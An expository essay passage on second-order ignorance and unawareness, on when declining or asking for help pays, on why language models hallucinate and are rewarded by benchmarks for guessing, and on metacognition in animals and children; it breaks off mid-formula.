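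Under the theorem, other people, such as a witness at the theatre, can still know that N.N. is unaware of his ignorance, and N.N. himself can know tomorrow that he was unaware of it today.

Fine also shows that someone with a list of questions cannot know that she is second-order ignorant about at least one of them, even without specifying which one. This is hard to accept, because sensible people seem to know that they have unknown unknowns. In *Don't We Know What We Don't Know?*, a St Petersburg University talk, Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen replied that people can justifiably assert such ignorance even though they cannot know it. A justified assertion is usually enough to act on. For example, an engineer can ask a colleague to check her design without first proving that it contains a flaw she has missed.

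The result also depends on positive introspection, which Williamson rejects. Fine proves that without it, logic no longer rules out knowing that one is second-order ignorant. Oddly, people who do not always know what they know may be able to recognise their second-order ignorance, which people who always know what they know could not do. If we add negative introspection instead, the problem disappears because nobody is ever second-order ignorant.

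### Never having thought of something

Economists care about unknown unknowns because people sign contracts without foreseeing everything that could go wrong. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who commissions a house and never considers that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. He does not know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he does not know about them.

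Unawareness, in this sense, means failing to think of a possibility, which is different from being unable to answer a question about it. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS because she had never thought of such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know.

The standard model lists every possible state of the world and represents a person's knowledge by the states she can rule out. Dekel and colleagues ask whether it can represent the man with the driveway, given three axioms:

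- If a person is unaware of something, he does not know it, and does not know that he does not know it.
- He can never know, of a particular thing, that he is unaware of it.
- If he is unaware of something, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose that the man is unaware of the regulations. By the last axiom, he is also unaware of his own unawareness. The first axiom then implies that he does not know that he does not know that he is unaware of the regulations. But by the middle axiom, the statement "he does not know that he is unaware of the regulations" is true in every possible state, which makes it a tautology, and the man does not know it. The usual models assume that people know all tautologies, so in those models nobody can be unaware of anything.

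Almost as serious a problem follows from the much weaker assumption that someone who is aware of a statement knows trivial truths about it, such as "if it is raining, it is raining". Dekel and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a person in any standard model who is unaware of one thing must be unaware of everything and know nothing.

Dropping negative introspection is not enough to model unawareness, as their version of Dr Watson shows. If a man breaks in, Watson's dog barks, and if a dog breaks in, his cat howls. One night he hears neither animal but fails to infer that neither intruder came. Without negative introspection, the model can represent him as not knowing that a man broke in and not knowing that he does not know, which looks like unawareness. But the model also implies that he is aware of being unaware of this possibility, which makes no sense.

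The problem arises because the same list of states describes both how the world might be and how the person thinks it might be. Someone who has never thought of the regulations should have a less detailed list than the economist who is studying him. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) developed a model that allows for real unawareness by using separate sets of states for less detailed and more detailed descriptions of the world. Philosophers still dispute whether every useful notion of awareness must satisfy the three axioms.

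A question mentions the thing it asks about, so a test made up of questions cannot show that a person or a language model was unaware of that thing beforehand, though it can reveal confident errors and well-judged refusals. To detect unawareness, an examiner would have to set an open task, such as planning a house, and see whether the plan accounts for a regulation that nobody has mentioned.

### Seeking help for a gap one cannot describe

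In Plato's *Meno* (1924 translation), Socrates admits that he has no idea what virtue is and proposes to look for it. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something he knows nothing about, and which of the things he does not know he will choose to look for. Even if Socrates came across it, Meno asks, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" Socrates restates this as the dilemma that nobody can inquire into what he knows, because he has no need to, or into what he does not know, because he does not know what to look for.

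People can partly describe most of what they do not know, but the dilemma treats knowledge as all or nothing. Epistemic logic expresses this partial knowledge through the order of its symbols. "Bob knows that someone murdered Dave" is K∃x Murder(x, Dave), where K means "Bob knows that" and ∃x means "there is someone, x". "There is someone whom Bob knows to have murdered Dave" is ∃x K Murder(x, Dave). When only the first is true, Bob does not know who the murderer is, but he can tell a detective exactly what he wants to know, and he has some idea of what a good answer would have to explain.

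This answers Meno's first two questions better than his third. Bob may not be able to tell whether the detective has named the right person, much as Socrates doubts in the *Charmides* that a layman can tell a doctor from a quack. Asking for help therefore requires knowing enough to describe what one does not know and enough to check the answer.

The man with the driveway has a harder problem, since he cannot ask about a regulation that has never crossed his mind. But Dekel and colleagues allow that a person may know he is unaware of something, as long as he does not know what it is. So the man can show his plans to someone who has built houses in the city and ask what he has missed. The 1940s doctor could have consulted a specialist about a patient whose symptoms did not fit any disease she knew. Both can ask for help by describing the plans or the symptoms, without naming the missing fact.

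N.N. has no such opening, because he sees neither a gap nor a puzzle. Someone in his position will get help only if he habitually checks things that seem certain or if another person speaks up. For a language model, such a habit could mean looking up some facts, such as who currently holds an office, whether or not it detects any uncertainty.

### Three criteria for crediting a system

We cannot require a system to recognise all of its ignorance, since no human could do so. We could more realistically ask that it behave well at the limits of its knowledge, that it be reliably less confident when it is wrong, or that it have access to its own state that an outside observer lacks.

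**Behaviour.** Users need good behaviour, and we can observe it without a theory of what happens inside the system. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to list everything they knew about particular topics, then checked whether the lists contained too much, too little or exactly the right amount. All the models they tested succeeded once they were large enough, and the researchers took this as evidence that the models are aware of their own knowledge.

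But a child who recites the alphabet and stops at Z also produces exactly the right number of letters, and she may have no idea how many she knows. A pocket calculator correctly displays "Error" whenever someone divides by zero, but it was the engineer who wrote the rule who knew about the limit. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a system knows its limits if a fixed rule or the end of a memorised list could produce the same behaviour. It is stronger evidence if the system also behaves well on unfamiliar questions that no designer anticipated.

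**Tracking.** A system meets this criterion if it is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, which the first section called discrimination. The best argument for this criterion comes from reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is, roughly, true belief produced by a reliable process, whether or not the believer knows anything about that process. On this view, a model knows that it does not know an answer if a reliable process led it to judge, correctly, that it does not.

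A person's confidence can track her errors even if she has not examined her own knowledge. For example, a student who has seen which exam questions most candidates get wrong can give low confidence to her answers on those questions. Her confidence will track her errors well, but she could predict her neighbour's errors in the same way.

It is less clear that the student lacks knowledge of her ignorance, because people often gain such knowledge by inference. Someone can be sure that he does not know a stranger's telephone number without searching his memory, because he has had no chance to learn it. The student has no way of noticing when she is an exception, for instance when she happens to know the answer to a hard question.

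A more serious weakness is that tracking is averaged over many questions. N.N. is well informed, and his confidence may be an excellent guide to most political facts, but it is a bad guide to this one. A signal can also track something that usually, but not always, goes with being right. *KnowRL* (2025), for example, trains models to judge what they can do partly by how consistent their judgements are, but N.N. would answer "Lincoln" every time.

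**Access.** Philosophers have long thought that people have privileged access to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without observing her own behaviour. Williamson similarly claims that we can sometimes tell what we know and do not know without observation, though we cannot do this for other people.

Researchers disagree about what a language model must do for its reports about itself to count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), by Comsa and Shanahan, proposes a lightweight definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too easy to satisfy. They require a process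 that gives more reliable information about the internal state than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. In their tests, models estimated their own randomness setting no better than they estimated other models' settings.

The invented birthdays in the first section show why the amount of computation matters. An outsider could find out that DeepSeek-V3 was guessing by asking it three times, but that takes three times the computation. If the model could flag its first answer as a guess, it would be using information that a reader of that answer did not have. This is the strongest argument for the access criterion, because the student with the exam statistics could not do the same for her neighbour.

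However, access does not guarantee accuracy. N.N. has better access than anyone to his own conviction, yet it misleads him, and the witness at the theatre knows that he is wrong without any access to his mind. Williamson also describes someone who feels indifferent about the result of a match until he finds himself disappointed and realises that he had been hoping for a different result.

A system also does not seem to need special access to its own workings to know its limits. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a mechanism that registers whether a language model knows a person or thing, and that appears to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about them. A model could use it to answer questions about its knowledge without examining the retrieval.

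The definition that Song and colleagues propose also makes self-knowledge depend on what other people can do, which is odd. If engineers invented a cheap instrument that read a model's internal state more reliably than the model could, the model would no longer count as introspecting, although nothing inside it had changed. The privileged access hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the model only with observers who analyse its behaviour from outside. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that experiments on whether models have such access have given mixed results.

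If a model's low confidence reliably picked out its errors on new questions, it would be strange to say the model knew nothing about its own ignorance just because an engineer could also predict those errors. Access is a better test of how a system knows its limits than of whether it knows them.

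## When admitting ignorance pays, and why models learn to guess

When a system can detect that it is likely to be wrong, the best response depends on the consequences of a mistake. Someone at a pub quiz loses nothing by guessing and should answer every question, but a nurse who half remembers a dose should look it up, because the wrong dose could harm the patient.

### When to decline

C. K. Chow worked out a rule for when to decline to answer while studying machines that read characters. The machine should reject an item whenever the probability that its best guess is correct falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection (Hellman and Raviv, *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, 1970). *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the rule to Chow's work of 1957. In *On optimum recognition error and reject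 tradeoff* (1970), Chow analysed how a machine's error rate depends on how much of its input it rejects.

The threshold is easy to derive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero, when the probability of being correct, p, is above L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. This value is the correctness threshold. With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is 0 and the system should always answer. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. Rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalising errors, so the earlier test, which gave half a point for declining, also had a threshold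 of 50%.

Some organisations cannot assign a loss to an unanswered question. They may instead want as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate below some limit, or as few errors as possible while answering some minimum share of the questions. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best strategy for either aim is of the same kind as Chow's. The system ranks questions by the loss it expects from its best answer and declines those above a cut-off.

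A designer who wants to send the least certain 30% of questions to a human therefore only needs the system's confidence to rank the questions correctly. A system that compares its stated confidence with a 75% threshold also needs the numbers to be accurate. The quiz-taker described earlier stated 90% confidence in her 60 right answers and 80% in her 40 wrong ones. At that threshold, with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, she would answer everything and score 60 − 120 = −60. System B accurately states 60% for every answer, so it would decline everything and score 0. She does worse than B even though her discrimination is perfect. With a threshold of 85%, she would answer only the 60 questions she gets right and score 60.

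Chow's rule also takes p as given, and p can be badly wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for declining to answer. One is ambiguity, as when two categories overlap and the available measurements cannot separate them. The other is novelty, as when a broken sensor produces readings unlike anything in the training data. Many standard classifiers learn where the boundary between categories lies but not what normal input looks like, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is novel. Similarly, the man who has not heard of Lincoln's death is almost certain of his answer, so under the rule he should give it even if the penalty were large.

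### When to ask for help

Declining leaves the question unanswered. *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) suggests another way to read the cost of abstaining, as the price of asking an expert instead. But experts make mistakes too. Suppose a helper is right with probability h and asking costs c, whatever the helper replies. If the system passes on the helper's answer, it earns on average

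h − (1 − h)L − c

Answering alone earns more than this when

p > h − c/(1 + L)

Below that level, asking is better than answering. It is also better than declining when it earns more than zero, which requires h > (L + c)/(1 + L). If the helper is not that good, the system should ignore it and follow Chow's rule.

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, the helper is right 95% of the time and asking deducts 0.2 points, then asking is worth 0.95 − 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. The system should answer alone only if it is more than 90% sure. A system that is 80% sure should therefore ask this helper, but if no one is available it should answer, because 80% is above the 75% threshold. The next table varies the penalty and keeps the helper the same.

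| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer rather than decline above | Average score from asking | Answer rather than ask above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.75 | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.70 | 85% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.60 | 90% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.30 | 93% |

Even with no penalty for wrong answers, a system that is less than 75% sure should ask for help. Scoring by accuracy alone removes the reason to abstain, but a system still has reason to seek help if the test allows it. As the penalty rises, the deduction for asking matters less and the helper's mistakes matter more. If the penalty is above 15, this helper is no longer reliable enough, and an unsure system should decline to answer.

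The calculation assumes that the system knows how good its helper is, which Socrates doubted in the *Charmides*. If the helper were really right only 75% of the time, asking would be worth −0.2 and declining would be better. The calculation also assumes that the helper is equally reliable on every question, but questions that are hard for the system may be hard for the helper too.

Systems A and B both know 60 of 100 answers, but only A can tell which ones it knows. Under accuracy scoring, both score 60. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer and no helper, A answers the 60 it knows and declines the rest, so it still scores 60. B is 60% sure of every answer, so it would lose points on average by guessing, and it scores 0 by declining them all. With the helper, each question they ask about adds 0.6 points. A answers 60 alone and asks about the other 40, for a total of 60 + 40 × 0.6 = 84,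 while B asks about all 100 and scores 60. Under the penalty, self-knowledge therefore gives A an advantage of 60 points without the helper and 24 with it.

| Scoring | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 60 | 60 |
| Penalty of 3, no helper | 60 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3, with the helper | 84 | 60 |
| Penalty of 3, helper takes at most 40 questions | 84 | 24 |

The helper helps B more than A, cutting A's lead from 60 points to 24. A good helper can make up for much of a system's lack of self-knowledge, but only if it has time for every question. In the last row, B has to pick its 40 questions blindly and decline the other 60, while A loses nothing from the limit.

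### Free information and what costs change

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that gathering more evidence before acting never lowers expected utility, as long as the evidence is free. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why we should act on a probability based on a lot of evidence rather than one based on a little, if each is correct given its evidence.

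The proof compares choosing an act now with choosing after seeing the result e of an experiment. P(e) is the probability of each result, and U(a, e) is the expected utility of act a given that result.

Choose now: max over a of Σ P(e) × U(a, e)

Look first: Σ P(e) × (max over a of U(a, e))

An agent who chooses now must pick one act for every possible result of the experiment, while an agent who looks first can pick the best act for each result. Since she can still pick the act she would have chosen without looking, her expected utility from choosing after she looks is at least as high as from choosing now. The two are equal only if a single act is best whatever the experiment shows.

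Suppose a system is 60% sure of an answer, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, and the system can check the answer without penalty. Without the check, it should decline and score 0. With the check, it answers only when it is right, so it scores 0.6 on average. For a system that is 95% sure, the check raises the average only from 0.8 to 0.95.

Good's theorem applies only when checking deducts a negligible amount from the score. If a check deducts 0.2 points, the system that is 60% sure should still check, but the system that is 95% sure should not, because the check is worth only 0.15 points to it. The check is worth most, 0.75 points, to a system exactly at the 75% threshold, and nothing to one that is certain its answer is right or certain it is wrong.

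A system with access to help still needs to know its own limits when each search takes time or money, because it has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong before it can tell whether a search is worth it. If perfect information were free and instant, A and B could both look up every answer, and both would score 100.

Another condition of the theorem is that looking must not change the situation. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who could look up the villain of a crime novel before choosing between the novel and a biography. The information is free, but it spoils the novel. In another of his cases, a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she predicts a man will take if he gets no further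 evidence. If her predictions are reliable, he is better off not reading a note that names the right box with 90% reliability, because he would follow it and sometimes miss the dollar.

Language models will rarely face psychologists of this kind. A more relevant condition on Skyrms's list is that the agent must expect to learn correctly from what she sees and then choose the best act. A model can do worse after a free search than before if it drops a correct answer because it misread a web page or trusted an incorrect one too much.

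### Why pretraining leads to false statements

A model with one chance in 365 of guessing a birthday should decline to answer if it loses more than 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3 nevertheless gave three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues explain such guesses first through pretraining and then through the tests that developers use afterwards.

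The first part rests on a link between producing statements and judging them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the same source as the training text and half of them plausible errors picked at random. A language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It can accept a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible plausible errors, and reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

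error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the source.

The proof considers the two ways in which sorting can go wrong:

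1. The model accepts a false statement. It must then produce that statement with probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so the mistake counts at least twice as heavily in the model's output as in the sorting.
2. The model rejects a valid statement. If δ is small, the model gives about the right total probability to the statements it rejects. But the valid ones among them can have at most |V|/|E| of that probability between them, since each is below the cut-off. The rest has to go to false statements.

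For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. Pretraining also tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, which is what pretraining optimizes. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. It concerns the probability the model assigns to each text, not the confidence expressed in its answers.

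The bound is low when valid and false statements are easy to tell apart, as with correct and incorrect spelling. It is high when there is no pattern to learn, as with a stranger's birthday, which can't be inferred from her name.

Another theorem estimates how often this happens. It uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model will not have seen about 20% of the birthdays that come up next. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

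The full bound subtracts some corrections from this figure:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the minimum error rate would be about 19% with a billion examples about birthdays, but only about 8% with a million. The bound is close to the best possible. In a supplement, Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that memorises every answer it has seen and, for other questions, guesses among the possible answers with equal probability. It abstains only as often as the training text does. With enough data, its error rate is no higher than roughly s.

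The setting is highly simplified. Every fact is random and unrelated to the others, each answer can be written in only one way, and the training text contains no errors and the same kinds of questions that users ask. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. They also say later experiments by other researchers largely confirm the relationship.

False statements can have causes other than rare facts. Language models are known to invent references, even though publications are mentioned repeatedly on web pages and in reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their clearest example of a poor model is the trigram model, an old type that predicted each word from only the previous two. Those two words don't determine whether "completely out of" should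 continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so if both are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

### Why hallucination is not inevitable

These theorems don't prove that language models must hallucinate. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. The inequalities still hold for it, because it abstains far more often than its training text does, which makes δ large. A more useful model could answer every question whose answer it had seen in training and abstain on the rest. In the simplified setting, it too would make no errors.

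The theorems therefore describe a conflict between avoiding errors and matching the training text. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the text does not remove the conflict, because the model also has to learn which questions to decline. After pretraining, further training can move the model away from matching the text, and Kalai and colleagues say that it should. A model can lose this kind of calibration and still state accurate confidence levels when asked.

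In a summary for OpenAI, where three of the four authors work or have worked, Kalai and colleagues reject the claims that hallucinations are inevitable and that only a large model can avoid them. A small model that knows no Māori can decline to answer a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to judge how confident to be in its answer. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a system that knew none of the answers gained nothing from self-knowledge and one that knew about half gained the most.

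### Why tests reward guessing

Models can learn to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they still guess because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This is Chow's rule with no penalty for wrong answers, so the threshold is 0 and a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

In a review of ten influential tests from four leaderboards, nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" would probably earn 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some factual errors could earn 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, ranks models by accuracy, though it also reports how well calibrated each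 one is.

Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Only about one in eleven of its additional answers was right. So GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, and declining them had lowered its accuracy score.

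The review shows what popular tests reward, but not how much those rewards have shaped the models. Measuring that would require comparing models that developers had built or selected under different scoring rules. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is evidence that the incentive to guess is not overwhelming, since the model often abstained and had lower accuracy as a result.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

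Penalizing errors is an old remedy that some school exams use. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would. They call this an open rubric. For example, the stated rule might be that an error loses 3 points, or that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. In both cases, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. If the stated penalty is zero, the model should give its best guess. Developers could modify existing tests this way instead of adding separate tests for hallucination, which get less attention.

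To see whether this would change developers' incentives, they tested which scoring rules would favour adopting a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. In February 2026 they tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models. Each cell below gives the average score per question without the method, then with it.

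| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

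The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the method lowers for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5 this share fell from about 44% to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The method therefore improves GPT-5's total score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of a point, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The method missed the remaining 14% because GPT-5 judged that its two answers agreed, and a consistency test cannot catch an error that the model repeats.

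When the rule was stated, the method helped all four models at every penalty. With no penalty, abstaining would be pointless, so the researchers used a different procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points in that column therefore come from having a second try, not from admitting ignorance. The second column shows that the method also does better under a penalty when the model isn't told about it. Stating the rule is still useful because it lets one model do well both when it should guess and when it should abstain.

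Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour without the extra method. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it was told about the 1-point penalty. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told there was no penalty, so it had been holding back some answers it could have got right. These models can evidently adjust their behaviour when told the stakes.

The models did not adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the method, so each would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The scores alone cannot show whether the models overestimated their chances (a failure of monitoring) or estimated them reasonably and answered anyway (a failure of control). The test was also not a fair comparison between the models, which ran on default settings at different costs.

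A scoring rule can only reward a model for using whatever ability it has to judge which of its answers are likely to be right. Telling B that the threshold is 75% only gives it a reason to decline every question. The three categories of right, wrong and abstain are also crude, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because they leave no room for replies such as "I would guess". A doctor might find a guess with a warning more useful than a bare answer or a refusal.

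The main caveat is that users rarely state a threshold, and a model that learns to be careful when a question mentions a penalty may still guess when it doesn't. Tests that leave the rule unstated are closer to ordinary use in this respect, and they could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than making up the capacity of a lift, but the person asking is unlikely to mention a penalty in either case.

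## Whether self-knowledge goes with intelligence in people and animals

Psychologists let animals choose whether to answer or decline long before anyone gave language models that choice. If recognising one's limits were a higher kind of intelligence than having answers, we might expect few animals to manage it, children to learn it late, and the most intelligent adults to be best at it. Researchers have evidence on each point, though they disagree sharply about the animals.

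### Animals that decline a test

In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues reported an experiment with Natua, a bottlenose dolphin. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes the task. Natua heard a tone, then touched one response if it was exactly 2,100 Hz and another if it was from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A third response earned no fish but let him skip the tone and go on to an easy one.

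Natua could tell most low tones from the high one, but his ability to tell them apart reached its limit at about 2,080 Hz. He used the third response, which skipped the trial, most at around 2,085 Hz. Observers who did not know which tone had played reported that he also swam slowly and waggled his head on these difficult tones. People who did the same task skipped trials in nearly the same pattern.

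This behavior looks like knowing when one does not know, but Natua could have learned it without monitoring anything about himself. He made most of his mistakes on the tones near his limit, so they brought him the fewest fish, and he could have learned that the third response gets rid of them. Smith and colleagues reply that probably no animal's hearing could pick out 2,085 Hz as a distinct "middle" sound when the tones came a minute apart. That is plausible, but it is an argument about hearing, not an experimental control.

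In 2001, Robert Hampton ran a control experiment that removed the sound or picture an animal might learn to avoid. *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (Crystal, 2019) explains the design. A rhesus monkey saw a clip-art image on a touchscreen, waited, and then, before any test images appeared, chose whether to take a memory test. If it picked the image it had seen, it got a favourite food, and if it picked another image, it got nothing. If it declined the test, it always got a less attractive food. On some trials the monkey had to take the test.

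When a monkey chose whether to take the test, nothing on the screen indicated whether it remembered the image. In results that Crystal reproduces, one monkey declined the test more often after longer delays. It was also more accurate on tests it chose to take than on forced ones, especially after long delays. The delay could have been a cue, so Hampton sometimes showed no image. The monkeys declined far more often on these trials than on others with the same delay.

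Foote and Crystal found the same two patterns in three rats in 2007. The rats heard a noise lasting 2 to 8 seconds and pressed one lever for "short" or another for "long". A right answer earned six pellets, a wrong one earned none, and declining to answer earned three. These rewards put the correctness threshold at 50%, the accuracy a rat would average by pressing a lever at random. Declining therefore could not raise a rat's average number of pellets, even when it had no idea of the answer. The rats seem to have preferred a certain reward to a gamble, so their choices reflect their attitude to risk as well as their uncertainty.

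Crystal has since lost confidence in this kind of evidence, including his own. The reason is a simple model that Smith and other colleagues published in 2008. Applied to the rats, it works like this:

1. Each noise leaves an impression of its length, which may be slightly wrong.
2. The tendency to press "short" is strongest for the shortest impressions and fades towards the middle. The tendency to press "long" does the same from the other end.
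3. The tendency to decline is weak but constant.
4. The strongest tendency wins.

The simulated rat declines difficult noises because, near the middle of the range, its tendencies to give either answer are both weaker than its constant tendency to decline. It also does worse on forced tests, since these include the difficult noises it would otherwise have declined. Crystal argues that the model also fits Hampton's monkeys if the strength of a fading memory takes the place of the noise. When no image was shown, the simulated monkey has no memory of one, so it declines.

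Smith and colleagues object that such models are abstract enough to fit a conscious person who is plainly reporting doubt, so the models cannot show what psychology lies behind the behaviour. If they are right, the behaviour cannot establish that psychology either.

The model is also partly compatible with metacognition. A monkey that declines whenever its memory is too weak roughly follows Chow's rule, with the strength of the memory in place of the probability of being right. By the tracking criterion, which requires only that an internal signal be lower when the answer is wrong, this could count as a simple way of knowing one's ignorance. It does not require the monkey to think about its own mind. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022) reports a similar position from Peter Carruthers and a colleague, who hold that apes monitor feelings such as uncertainty and effort,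 not their knowledge as such.

Some later experiments suggest that declining to answer involves a separate process from answering. Two macaques had to judge whether a box on a screen contained few or many lit pixels, and could skip difficult trials. Smith and colleagues report that when the macaques had to hold something else in memory at the same time, they skipped far less often but otherwise responded much as before. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024) describes studies in which disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex impaired monkeys' confidence judgements without making their answers less accurate. Monkeys can also carry their use of a skip option over to new tasks, which would be surprising if they had only learned to avoid particular stimuli.

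Smith and colleagues say there is now a consensus that some animals share aspects of human metacognition. Crystal thinks announcing a consensus will not settle the matter. He wants researchers to write down an equally explicit model of metacognition and look for experiments whose results only that model can explain.

It is also unclear whether more intelligent species do better at metacognition. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* lists reports of it in dolphins, rats, macaques, chimpanzees, orangutans and western scrub jays. Pigeons gave promising results in 1999 that later work called into question. But a species can fail because the test does not suit it. Crystal, for example, says newer methods may change an old conclusion about capuchin monkeys. Hampton (2019) leaves the question of which species have metacognition to future research.

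Great apes can sometimes work out that they are unsure because they lack a piece of information, and then go and get it. This may be a more advanced form of self-knowledge, but Hampton reports that monkeys also seek information when they are ignorant, so it does not clearly distinguish apes from monkeys.

### Children who ask for help

The animals in these studies could decline a test, but they could not ask anyone for help. Goupil and colleagues reported in 2016 that 20-month-old infants asked a parent for help when they did not know where a toy was. Children of this age can say very little, so they can apparently show that they don't know something before they can say so.

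Toddlers also ask for help in everyday life. *Growing Communicators* (2026), an analysis of how toddlers communicate with their caregivers, found that they were seeking information or help in just over 8% of the interactions they started, or about five times an hour. These figures alone do not show that the children recognised a gap in their knowledge, because a toddler who holds out a jar may know what is in it but be unable to open it. To tell whether a child is asking because they lack knowledge, an experimenter has to control what the child knows, for example by hiding a toy.

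In *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012) adapted the animal experiments for young children. The children judged whether a colour was more pink or more blue, and could ask for help to get the information they needed. They asked most often when the colour was close to the midpoint. The objection to the dolphin experiment also applies here, since the children could have learned to ask for help whenever they saw a purplish colour.

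A simple form of self-knowledge, such as an infant's awareness that she has lost track of a toy, therefore seems to develop early. Socrates had something much more demanding in mind, such as an adult's realisation that he does not know whether death is an evil.

### Separating self-knowledge from skill

Adults can rate their confidence in each answer, which gives researchers much more data. But people who are good at a task also have better evidence about which of their answers are right. To find out whether these people are also better at judging themselves, researchers have to separate that ability from skill at the task.

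The usual method starts with a measure of skill called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Suppose a woman looks at a series of noisy images and says whether each contains a faint pattern. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

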